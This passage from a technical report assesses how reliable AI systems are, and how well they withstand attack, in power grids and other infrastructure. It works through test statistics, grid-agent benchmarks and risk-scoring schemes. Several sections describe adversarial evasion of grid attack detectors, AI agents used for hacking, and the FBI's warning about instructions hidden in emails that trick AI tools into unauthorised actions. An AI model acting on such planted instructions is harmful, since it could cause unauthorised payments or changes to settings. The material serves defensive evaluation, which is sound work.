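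Statisticians can correct for similar test cases if they know how strongly the results are correlated. For example, if 3,000 tests come from 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of tests is 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 275. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 92. A tester can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures, because every result is the same, so the tester has to assume a value or make the scenarios more varied.

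### Changed conditions and updated models

A failure rate is an average over conditions, so it changes when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 tests in proportion to a year's demands, 1 per cent of which occur in storms, and the model passes them all. The upper confidence limit on the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but only 30 of the tests involved storms, so the limit for storms alone is 9.5 per cent. If storms account for 20 per cent of demands in a bad month, the test results don't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent that month. A tester who included more storms could have found this out in advance, though the tests would then have given a less direct estimate of the yearly average.

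That example assumes the engineer knows which conditions are difficult. *SafePowerGraph* (2026), a benchmark for neural networks that approximate grid calculations, gives reason to doubt that. It tested the networks under several kinds of change, including line outages, and found that changes in energy prices were the hardest for them. Prices affect which power stations run and therefore where power flows. At the slack bus, which balances supply and demand in the model grid, errors in one quantity were up to five orders of magnitude larger than under conditions like those in training. An engineer who stress-tested such a network only with line outages would have missed the hardest condition.

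An update raises a similar problem, since the tests measured a model that the plant no longer uses. A system that faces 100 demands a day would take a month to reach 3,000, so monthly updates would make the evidence out of date as soon as it was complete. Engineers can run a stored set of tests on each new version. The result is valid if the vendor has never used those tests to train or tune the model, but utilities may struggle to verify that.

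How often an AI system fails also depends on the software around the model. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) ran the same language models in two harnesses, the programs that pass a model its tasks and carry out its commands. On 41 engineering tasks, GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 out of 1 with one harness and 0.44 with the other, which was built for editing code. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is wide enough that a utility should treat a new harness as a new system.

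### AI in safety functions

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Which failure rate an operator has to measure depends on which of these three cases applies.

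When AI performs the safety function, such as recognising that a person has stepped into a robot's path, the operator needs to know the AI's own probability of failure on demand. Establishing this at level 3 takes thousands of varied, independent tests, repeated after each update.

A conventional safeguard makes the task far easier. Suppose an AI controller lets the pressure in a boiler rise too high once every two years, and a mechanical relief valve fails on one demand in 500. The boiler will then reach a dangerous pressure about once in 1,000 years. The operator only has to show that the AI makes this error no more than once every two years, and six years of operation without the error would support that with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation does not hold if one cause can disable both the controller and the valve. It also becomes harder if the AI makes the error more than once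 a year, because the valve then falls outside the low-demand bands of IEC 61508.

When AI helps design a conventional safety function, engineers can test the finished product as they would any other, so the AI's mistakes matter only if the tests miss them.

TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says the series gives specific details on machine learning and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety. The comment period for a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026.

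### Testing an agent's search for dangerous outages

For an agent, one demand may be an entire engineering study. The agent chooses which calculations to run, reads the results and decides when to stop, so a tester has to judge whether it ran the right calculations as well as whether its numbers are correct.

Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, built a test of this kind around a common problem in grid planning. Operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. Some pairs of losses would still overload the remaining equipment, and there are far more pairs than single losses, so engineers need to find the worst pairs without studying every one in detail.

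The test, published in June 2026, uses a small standard grid with 39 buses and 46 branches (lines and transformers), which gives 1,035 possible double outages. An agent may check 80 of them with an exact calculation and must then report the 20 it considers worst. It has two tools that rank outages by rough estimates, one that runs the exact check, and one that relieves overloads by changing how much each power station produces (redispatch). Mylonas and colleagues repeated the test at eight operating points, with the same lines but different patterns of demand and generation. The scoring program calculates all 1,035 outages, but the agent never sees those results.

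The severity of an outage is the sum of the overloads it causes, plus a penalty if it splits the grid into islands. Mylonas and colleagues define several measures from it:

- Evidence-backed recall is the share of the 20 worst outages that the agent both checked and reported.
- Regret is the severity of the worst outage minus the severity of the worst one the agent checked. It is zero if the agent checked the worst outage.
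- The false-safe rate is the share of all dangerous outages that are missing from the agent's list of checked and reported cases.
- The severity-weighted false-negative score, a measure of severity-weighted misses, is the same share with each outage weighted by its severity.

An agent that correctly guessed the 20 worst outages without checking them would have an evidence-backed recall of zero, because an engineer who received the list could not tell a lucky guess from a sound study.

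| Method | Checks used (of 80) | Evidence-backed recall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading-based screen | 80 | 0.519 ± 0.024 | 0 |
| Mixed screen | 80 | 0.225 ± 0.025 | 0 |
| Random choice | 80 | 0.079 ± 0.059 | 1.223 ± 0.842 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 0.300 ± 0.214 | 0.691 ± 0.770 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 0.081 ± 0.024 | 1.743 ± 0.108 |
| Command-R | 19 | 0.019 ± 0.050 | 0.772 ± 1.336 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 0.013 ± 0.033 | 3.054 ± 0.567 |

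The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. GPT-5.5 was the best of the language models and found about 6 of the 20 worst outages on average. A simple script found more than 10 by ranking pairs of branches by how heavily loaded they are before the outage and checking the top 80. GPT-5.5 had the same ranking as one of its tools, so it could have matched the script by checking the top 80 results. Qwen3.5 did something similar with the other ranking tool, which was a poor guide on this grid, and did no better than random choice.

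GPT-5.5's recall was also erratic. Its standard deviation was 0.214, or about 4 outages out of 20, compared with half an outage for the script. Treating the eight operating points as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.12 to 0.48 for its average recall, which is still below the script's average. But all eight points come from the same grid, so the uncertainty about other grids is larger.

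GPT-5.5 did better on regret. Its regret was 0.691 and the worst outage had a severity of about 18, so the worst case it checked was, on average, about 96 per cent as severe as the actual worst. An operator who wants to know how bad a double outage could get might find this acceptable, but it would not be acceptable to one who needs a list of outages to prepare for.

Command-R failed in a different way, by never submitting a report in seven of the eight runs. It did check some severe outages, with a recall of 0.131 if the scorer counts everything it checked. A score based only on the quality of its search would not reflect its failure to report.

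None of the language models tried to relieve the overloads, although all of them had the redispatch tool. Only one scripted method used it, and it cut the average severity of the 20 worst outages by 7.7 per cent. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted repairs in a separate test. It fixed 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3 per cent. The results show that an agent can use such tools if its developers build it for the purpose. They don't show that one agent is better than the other, because the two tests use different cases and rules.

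### Why a perfect agent gets a poor false-safe rate

A false-safe error is the most dangerous kind in this task, because operators don't prepare for an outage they believe to be harmless. But an agent's false-safe rate in PowerAgentBench-SS can't fall below about 0.62. Mylonas and colleagues count the most severe 5 per cent of double outages, 52 cases, as dangerous, and an agent may report only 20. Even if all 20 are dangerous and the agent has checked each one, it leaves out the other 32, which gives a rate of 32 ÷ 52.

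Without the explanation, a reader might conclude from that figure that the agent had overlooked most of the danger. The severity-weighted miss rate can be lower, because a perfect agent would report the worst cases and leave out the milder ones, but it can't reach zero either. Mylonas and colleagues define both measures but don't report them for the agents they tested. Based on the recall figures, GPT-5.5's average false-safe rate is between 0.62 and 0.88, and the script's is between 0.62 and 0.80.

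The simplest fix would be to let agents report at least 52 outages. Another would be to compare each score with the best achievable one, so that a perfect agent gets zero. A deeper problem would remain, because "dangerous" here means "among the worst 5 per cent", so a very robust grid and a fragile one would each have 52 dangerous outages. Mylonas and colleagues allow for a definition based on physical limits instead, and a utility would need such a definition to relate the false-safe rate to blackouts.

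### The simplified grid

Mylonas and colleagues calculate power flows with a direct-current (DC) approximation, which engineers use for ordinary alternating-current grids despite its name. It assumes that voltages stay close to normal, which makes the equations linear and very quick to solve. The approximation can detect an overloaded line but not a voltage collapse, in which voltages fall so far that customers lose supply even though no line is overloaded. The test also leaves out reactive power limits, the detailed limits of generators and the automatic adjustment of transformers. Its developers warn against using it in place of a full security analysis.

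Even a full calculation of steady conditions can miss voltage problems that follow a short circuit. Tsybina and colleagues had their agent find the cheapest way to run the 10,000-bus grid, and the result passed its voltage checks. After simulated short circuits, however, between 32 and 67 buses settled slightly above their voltage limits, by at most 0.044 per cent of normal voltage. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) is a companion benchmark for studies of how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance.

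Size is another difference. The scoring program checks all 1,035 double outages on the small grid, so the limit of 80 is artificial. It simulates the situation on a large grid, where 10,000 branches would give about 50 million pairs. It is not known whether an agent that searches well among 1,035 pairs would also search well among 50 million.

### Results from newer models

OpenAI and its competitors have released several generations of models since GPT-5.5, but no one has published a rerun of the double-outage search with a newer model. The closest result comes from *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026), a November report from the company Grid Agents that adapted PowerAgentBench-SS into 15 questions about single outages. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 per cent when it could write and run code, and 41.8 per cent when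 it had to answer from a written description of the grid.

Those questions are easier in one important way, because an agent can calculate the effects of all single outages instead of choosing which to check. Huang and colleagues also wrote seven questions about double outages, and every system with tools answered all of them. In their published example, the agent has to say which of three pairs of lines would cause the highest loading if lost. The newer agents can evidently calculate the effect of a double outage reliably, but the results don't show whether these agents would now beat the loading-based script at finding the worst double outages.

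GPT-5.5 did far better on other tests. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, it gave workable answers to 40 of 41 published engineering tasks and to all 41 in a freshly generated set. Most of those tasks state a compact problem and ask for a solution. Every model that *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) tested succeeded every time on a 118-bus grid when its job was to pass a defined problem to a conventional solver. GPT-5.5's low recall in the outage search was therefore probably due more to how it used its 80 checks than to difficulty with the calculations. A utility using an agent for such a search could reduce the risk by having a script choose the first cases.

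Under the bound from failure-free testing, a system that answers 15 out of 15 questions correctly could still have a failure rate as high as 18 per cent, and one that answers 41 out of 41 could have a rate as high as 7 per cent. Huang and colleagues' product, Grid Studio, passed 516 of 519 tasks, which would normally give an upper limit of about 1.5 per cent. However, they extended its tools when a benchmark required a type of study it didn't yet support, then reran the affected tasks. The 1.5 per cent limit is therefore too optimistic for tasks the developers haven't seen.

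Testers' errors can also affect the count. On one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents all correctly identified the faulty section of a network, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it placed the fault on the wrong side of a sensor. The program's built-in checks missed the mistake because they relied on the same code. Trashchenkov recommends that testers inspect any task that every agent fails in the same way. An error that marked wrong answers as correct would make an unsafe system look safe, and it would be harder to find because testers are less likely to investigate a pass.

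### Changing the test until the system fails

A fixed benchmark scores one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. The department developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It argues that traditional benchmarks change only the model and hold everything else constant, so they may not predict how a system will perform in a plant where everything else changes too.

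Stormbreaker supports two kinds of experiment. In configuration transfer, a tester varies one or more components, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. Changing one component at a time makes clear what caused any difference. In limit discovery, the tester makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) shows why configuration matters. It describes four agents that analysed a grid and put low cost ahead of a workable solution because the prompt mentioned cost first. A benchmark with a single prompt would have recorded this as a weakness of the models. In a configuration-transfer experiment, a tester could swap the order of cost and feasibility in the prompt and keep everything else the same. If the agents then reversed their priorities,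 the utility would know that it had to fix the prompt and that buying a different model might not help.

Testing one change at a time can miss failures caused by combinations. For example, a new prompt and a new tool might each be harmless alone but cause failures together. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five components with three options each give 243 configurations, and at 3,000 tests per configuration, a tester would need 729,000 tests to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for all of them. A utility could instead keep most of its configuration fixed, test that thoroughly, and use smaller experiments to learn which changes require a new round of testing.

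Limit discovery can identify conditions in which a system fails much more often than its average. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the coding agent with GPT-6.1 Sol failed 23 of 519 tasks, or 4.4 per cent. It failed about 1 per cent of tasks on grids with up to 2,000 buses and about 17 per cent on larger ones. A utility that applied the overall rate to a 5,000-bus model would probably see about four times as many failures as it expected. A tester could increase the grid size step by step to find roughly where the failure rate starts to rise, and the utility could then use the agent only for studies of smaller grids.

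Knowing the level of difficulty at which a system fails doesn't show how often it fails, though. A language model may fail a scenario once and pass it the next time, so a tester has to repeat the test many times at each level to learn how quickly performance declines. The tester also has to choose how to make the scenario harder. With the neural networks in *SafePowerGraph*, a tester who kept removing power lines might have found a comfortable margin and missed the much larger errors caused by a change in energy prices.

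The department's announcement of Stormbreaker contains no test results, so it doesn't show how much the method improves predictions of performance in a real plant. To turn a limit into a failure rate, an operator would also need to know how often conditions go beyond it. Weather and demand records can help estimate that for storms and heatwaves, but not for how often a vendor will change the model.

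## How well an AI system withstands attack

A low failure rate in ordinary use offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs on which a model fails. A model that misreads one pattern of sensor readings in 100,000 would do very well in tests for accidental failure, but an attacker who found that pattern and could reproduce it would make the model fail every time.

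To measure how well an AI system withstands attack, testers attack it themselves. The attack success rate is the share of their attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on which goal the testers choose. In a hypothetical test of an assistant for grid operators, 200 attempts might change the assistant's answer 60 times and produce an unsafe recommendation 20 times. An experienced operator would follow only one of those 20 recommendations. The attack success rate would be 30 per cent if the goal were to change the answer, 10 per cent if it were to produce an unsafe recommendation, and 0.5 per cent if it were to produce one that an experienced operator would follow.

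Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs altered by an attacker that a model still answers correctly. If an attack lowers accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent, the model gets 30 per cent of the altered inputs wrong, but it would have got 5 per cent wrong without the attack. The attack therefore made 25 of every 95 correct answers wrong, a success rate of about 26 per cent.

Neither figure means much without the limits on the attacker. Anyone who can replace a model's entire input can make it produce any output they like, so testers restrict which inputs the attacker may change and by how much. They also decide whether the attacker can see inside the model (a white-box test) or can only submit inputs and watch the results (a black-box test). In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026), most black-box attackers could try about 600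 variations of each input. Islam and Shihavuddin treat this as an upper limit on what a real attacker could do.

### A test on grid attack detectors

Some utilities use machine learning to detect false data injection, in which an intruder alters meter readings to mislead the control room about the state of the grid. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker could fool such a detector.

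Researchers trained a random forest, a model in which hundreds of simple decision trees vote, to detect attacks from recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements. The recordings covered normal operation and five kinds of attack, and were divided into 1,529 half-second windows. Before anyone tried to fool it, the detector had a macro-F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. Macro-F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged over the categories.

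Each attacker could change a measurement by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. Hoque and colleagues then repeated the attacks on a detector they had trained on altered examples.

| Attacker | Score, original detector | Score, detector trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tries random changes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Plans changes on a substitute model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adapts changes to the real detector's responses | 0.67 | 0.82 |
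| Does the same and also alters network data | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The attacker with a substitute model did no better than the one making random changes, because the substitute was a poor guide to the real detector. A tester who tried only those two attacks would have greatly overestimated the detector's resistance. In a more extreme case, one of Islam and Shihavuddin's detectors, which normally scored 0.56, scored 0.52 against an attack designed on a different model and 0.01 against an attack designed for that detector.

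Even the starting score of 0.96 was too high, because Hoque and colleagues had shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test sets. The detector was therefore often tested on windows right next to ones it had trained on. When they trained it on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, the average score was 0.88. The recordings also came from a public dataset with a separate session for each kind of attack, so the detector may have learned to recognise the sessions.

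Defences have drawbacks too. Adding random noise to the inputs and taking a majority vote raised the score against the adaptive attacker from 0.67 to 0.80, but the detector then gave false alarms in 9.1 per cent of normal windows, or about 650 an hour at two windows a second.

### When fooling the model isn't enough

The attackers in the table edited the detector's inputs directly, whether or not a real grid could produce the altered values. Electrical measurements have to agree with one another. If 100 megawatts flow into a junction and meters on the two outgoing lines show 60 and 40, changing the 60 to 50 leaves 10 megawatts unaccounted for. Control rooms already use bad-data detection to check for such mismatches. Islam and Shihavuddin found that, on two simulated grids, this check flagged every record altered without regard to the physics of power flow.

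An attack on an image classifier quickly becomes more likely to work as the change to the picture gets larger. With grid models, according to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), larger changes to the data tend to trigger bad-data detection before the attack success rate gets high.

Some attacks still succeed when they have to obey physical constraints. Hoque and colleagues ran a second test on a simulated grid with 14 buses, where the attacker could use only readings that were consistent with a simplified model of the grid. The detector's score fell from 0.97 to 0.33. Half the samples were normal and half were attacked, so a detector that labelled everything normal would also score 0.33, which suggests that the attack worked nearly every time. When some lines were unmetered and the attacker also had to keep a meaningful error in the grid's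 estimated state, the detector caught 26 per cent of attacks. Training it on physically consistent attacks raised this to 53 per cent.

The attacker in these tests knew the grid's full layout, which is hard to learn. An attacker with partial knowledge was the easiest to detect, because the false readings were large and inconsistent with each other. A success rate measured against a fully informed attacker is useful as a worst case, but it would exaggerate the danger from most intruders.

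An attack can also pass every check and do no harm. In another of Hoque and colleagues' tests, the attacker succeeded by shifting the estimated voltage angle at one point by 4 degrees without triggering bad-data detection. The test ended there, so it did not show whether anyone would lose power. That depends on what operators or automatic controls do with the false estimate, and on whether relays (devices that disconnect faulty equipment using their own measurements) would limit the damage. According to the *Technical Report*, the changes that best hide an attack from a model also tend to weaken the attack's physical effect.

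*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) studies a different kind of model, a neural network that replaces the usual calculation of power flows. A search found inputs that made the network badly wrong about voltage in 64 of 90 cases, with errors of 4 to 6 per cent of normal voltage. Most of these cases required changes to no more than two inputs. The true number of vulnerable cases could be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists. Errors of this size could mislead a planner who relied on the network alone, but confirming important results with a conventional calculation would catch them.

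### Mjölnir and comparisons between models

In April 2026 the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. Utilities and vendors can upload a model and run a range of attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something else fails. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), Mjölnir will provide "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which model is most robust and by how much. The department's testbed for language models and agents, Stormbreaker, builds on Mjölnir.

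Running products through the same attacks under the same limits would help a utility choose between vendors that test their own products. If one vendor reports that random changes defeat its product 5 per cent of the time, and another reports that adaptive attackers defeat its product 20 per cent of the time, the second product may well be stronger, but the utility can't tell from those figures.

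But it isn't obvious what counts as the same attack. Islam and Shihavuddin's detector looked robust against an attack designed on another model but failed badly against one designed for it. A single set of altered inputs can therefore favour whichever model least resembles the one used to design them. Islam and Shihavuddin recommend giving each model its own attack where possible. The models then undergo different attacks, but each is tested under conditions closer to its worst case. It is unclear from the launch announcement which approach Mjölnir uses.

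Risk also depends on what a utility lets a model do and how often anyone attacks it, so a difference in how well two models withstand attack doesn't measure the difference in their risk.

### From one attempt to many

A 2 per cent attack success rate sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If 50 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>50</sup> = 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent

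Real attempts are rarely independent. A model with no built-in randomness always gives the same response to the same input, so repeating a failed attack 50 times achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula suggests. If each failure raised the chance of success on the next attempt by one percentage point, the overall chance would pass 64 per cent on the 13th attempt.

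Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI hacking frameworks search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run. The NCSC's evidence comes from break-ins to ordinary computer systems, but an attacker could attack an AI model just as persistently.

Those frameworks are also noisy, which gives defenders a chance to stop an attack early. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of getting the attacker blocked for good, the attacker's overall chance cannot exceed 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17 per cent, however many attempts they plan. A utility could therefore reduce its risk substantially without changing the model. The calculation fails if the attacker can return under another identity, and the NCSC warns that future frameworks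 may be quieter.

### Four schemes that measure different things

Security specialists have several established ways to describe exposure to attack, and people easily mistake one for another.

| Scheme | What it measures | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity of one software vulnerability | Score from 0 to 10 | How often attackers will try |
| AIVSS | Severity of a vulnerability in an AI system | Score from 0 to 10 | How often attackers will try |
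| IEC 62443 security levels | Strength against a class of attacker | Level from 1 to 4 | Frequency of attack and size of loss |
| FAIR | Frequency and size of losses | Usually money per year | Harm that nobody has priced |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw by how an attacker would reach it, how hard it is to exploit and how much it would compromise the affected system. Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but the published base score is the same whether the flaw is in an office server or a computer that runs a water treatment works. People can also score the same flaw differently.

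Fixing flaws in order of their severity scores is a weak defence against attackers who combine them. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attacks that quickly link several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new official term for AI). The FBI advises organisations to first close the openings that lead to critical systems, even if a generic severity list ranks them low.

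CVSS also fits AI awkwardly, because a model that relies on a falsified manual may have no faulty line of code to repair. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) as an AI-specific alternative. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, develops a version for AI agents that builds on CVSS and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. These factors help an operator distinguish a flaw in an agent that can open a valve from the same flaw in one that can only write a report. The result is still a severity score, so an AIVSS score of 8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of attack, or twice the risk of a 4.

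IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, defines security levels by the threat each one protects against. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 protects against similarly skilled attackers with extensive resources and high motivation. An operator divides a plant into zones, sets a target level for each and compares it with the level the zone achieves.

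This means the operator doesn't have to estimate how often attacks will happen, but still has to judge which attackers to expect. AI is making that harder by letting unskilled people use skilled methods. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the intruder gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a weakness. The case suggests that operators should stop relying on attackers' lack of skill as a lasting protection. It isn't evidence that amateurs can now defeat a level 3 zone, because the weakness was of a well-known type, and the NCSC likewise found nothing new in the weaknesses behind the recent British incidents.

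A high security level also doesn't guarantee a robust model. Access controls and network separation can keep intruders out of a level 3 zone, but the model inside may still accept a false reading from a trusted sensor.

### A worked example with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the only one of the four that produces an expected loss. It breaks risk into three main quantities:

annual loss = threat event frequency × vulnerability × loss magnitude

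Threat event frequency is the number of attacks per year. Vulnerability here means the probability that an attack causes a loss, although in CVSS the word means a flaw in software. Multiplying the two gives the loss event frequency. Analysts can break the quantities down further, for instance by separating the direct cost of an outage from later costs such as fines.

The following example concerns an AI assistant that recommends switching actions to grid operators. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

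| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack campaigns per year | 4 |
| Attempts per campaign | 50 |
| Attack success rate per attempt | 2% |
| Chance that an operator follows the bad recommendation | 10% |
| Chance that the action causes an outage | 25% |
| Loss per outage | $2 million |

If the attempts are independent, a campaign has a 64 per cent chance of producing a bad recommendation. Multiplying this by 10 per cent and then by 25 per cent gives a vulnerability of about 1.6 per cent. Four campaigns a year would therefore cause about 0.064 outages a year, or one every 16 years, for an expected annual loss of about $127,000. The utility would lose nothing in most years and $2 million in a year with an outage.

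Analysts give each input a range. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible losses, including the rare severe ones.

The spread can still be wrong if the inputs are related. Jackson and colleagues point out that some FAIR-style models treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. Suppose an outage costs $6 million in the four peak hours and $1.2 million at other times, giving the $2 million average over the day. An attacker who always strikes at the peak would cause an expected loss of about $380,000 a year, three times the first estimate, even if the number of attacks and their success rate stayed the same.

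Better testing of the model would improve this estimate less than better data on the number of campaigns would. If the true attack success rate could be anywhere from 1 to 4 per cent, the chance that a 50-attempt campaign succeeds ranges from 39 to 87 per cent, so a fourfold uncertainty in the test result becomes roughly a twofold uncertainty in the loss. A fourfold uncertainty in the number of campaigns produces a fourfold uncertainty in the loss, and no laboratory can measure that number.

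### How often attackers try

Analysts usually estimate attack frequency from past incidents. Events in late 2026 were a hard test of that method.

Japan's privacy regulator publishes the most detailed figures. It received 1,256 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, or about 3.4 a day. From 1 to 16 October it received 830, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). A forecast based on the previous year's rate would have been about 55 reports for those 16 days. A forecast based on September's 303 reports, a figure given in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), would have been only about 160.

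These figures count reports, and one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. If the average attack produced five reports in October and one in September, the number of attacks per day would hardly have changed. Such a shift seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, which had been building since July, but the published totals can't rule it out. Companies also report breaches when they discover them, so some of those reported in October may have begun earlier. The figures leave out finance and telecommunications, two of the infrastructure sectors an analyst would most want to include.

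The reports also don't measure how often attackers try. Each one records a successful breach, so the total would rise if attackers made the same number of attempts but succeeded more often. An analyst who entered that total in FAIR as the threat event frequency and then multiplied by vulnerability would count vulnerability twice.

British evidence points the same way as Japan's but gives no figures. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued security patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which could mean 20 per cent more or 20 times as many. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC also forecasts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

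In the United States, the FBI reported on 5 December that attackers had used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. It named government and law enforcement as examples, and most of the technical details concern logins, web applications and cloud accounts. CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Neither agency's statement includes a rate or an example of an attacker disrupting physical equipment.

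Together, these reports are good evidence that break-in rates from before the autumn of 2026 are now too low for ordinary computer systems. They are much weaker evidence about how much AI contributed. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the Japanese breaches are thought to have involved AI.

Almost all of this evidence concerns attacks that use AI. The worked example needs the frequency of attacks on AI, for which there is almost no evidence. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer tickets to trick an organisation's AI tools into unauthorised actions, but it doesn't report how often anyone has tried this. It recommends that no tool reading such material be able to make payments or change settings without human approval.

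Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems may become more common together. An intruder who uses AI to break into a utility's office network might then alter the manuals that the utility's AI grid assistant reads. The number of intruders who would do this is unknown, since stealing data or demanding a ransom may pay better.

Long averages adjust slowly to a change like this. If a utility recorded 20 attacks in five years and then four in a single month, its average would rise only from 4 to 4.7 a year, although the latest month corresponds to 48 a year. A rate based only on the latest month would adjust faster, but four attacks are too few to distinguish a lasting change from a bad month. When records are this thin, an alternative is to use scenario models, which estimate attacks from attackers' goals and abilities.

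For the grid assistant, the assumed frequency of campaigns matters more than any other input. Japan's daily reports in early October were about 15 times the previous year's rate. If campaigns against the assistant rose by the same factor, from 4 to 60 a year, the expected loss would rise from $127,000 to about $1.9 million. A safeguard that halves the vulnerability and costs $200,000 a year would lose money at 4 campaigns a year, break even at about 13, and save far more than it costs at 60. The utility therefore only has to judge whether it faces more or fewer than 13 campaigns a year.

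## How failures spread and how quickly they are contained

The worked example for the grid assistant used a fixed average loss of $2 million per outage, but the loss from the same model error can range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the plant. Suppose a monitoring model at a waterworks classifies a failing pump as healthy. If the waterworks has two spare pumps and a reservoir with 18 hours' supply, staff find the stopped pump on their next round and nobody loses water. If the pump is the only one that feeds a hospital whose tank holds one hour's supply, the hospital may run out of water. If a scheduling tool uses the model's output to take the spare pumps out of service for maintenance, an error about one pump can shut down the whole station.

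As with the demand forecasters, the damage depends on spare capacity, but also on how long staff have to react and what else uses the model's output. Thapa and colleagues call the reach of such a failure its "consequence radius". They advise operators to limit it in advance by restricting what an AI system may do and connect to, and by keeping a way to reverse its actions.

### The CSIRO review

In a review published in August 2026, Thapa and colleagues try to describe how AI changes the security of infrastructure as a whole. They searched for research and official reports from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. They then examined these sources with 50 questions, ten for each of five "dimensions" of risk, and merged the questions into 21 categories.

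| Dimension | What it covers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways to compromise an AI system through its data, model or suppliers | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | Spread of failures through shared models, data and automated decisions | 23 |
| Control authority | Whether people can still intervene effectively | 40 |
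| Response capacity | Whether an organisation can detect, contain and recover from a failure | 35 |

The last column adds up to more than 226 because one source can count under several dimensions. It counts publications, so it doesn't measure how often failures occur. Propagation has about a seventh as many sources as capability emergence, a shortage that Thapa and colleagues attribute to how hard propagation is to observe. They describe their work as a qualitative synthesis and acknowledge that their choice of dimensions may have influenced their findings. They also left out accidental failures with no connection to security, so their work would hardly cover a forecasting model that simply goes wrong in a heatwave.

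From the constraints that operators work under, the review derives five criteria for judging a safeguard:

- Detection-to-containment latency measures how quickly staff get unsafe behaviour under control.
- Explainability and interpretability concern whether an explanation helps staff decide to trust, override or escalate a recommendation under time pressure.
- Adversarial robustness means staying safe when an attacker combines methods, for example falsified data and help from an insider.
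- Supply-chain risk mitigation requires an operator to know which models, data and services a system depends on, and to be able to roll back a bad one quickly.
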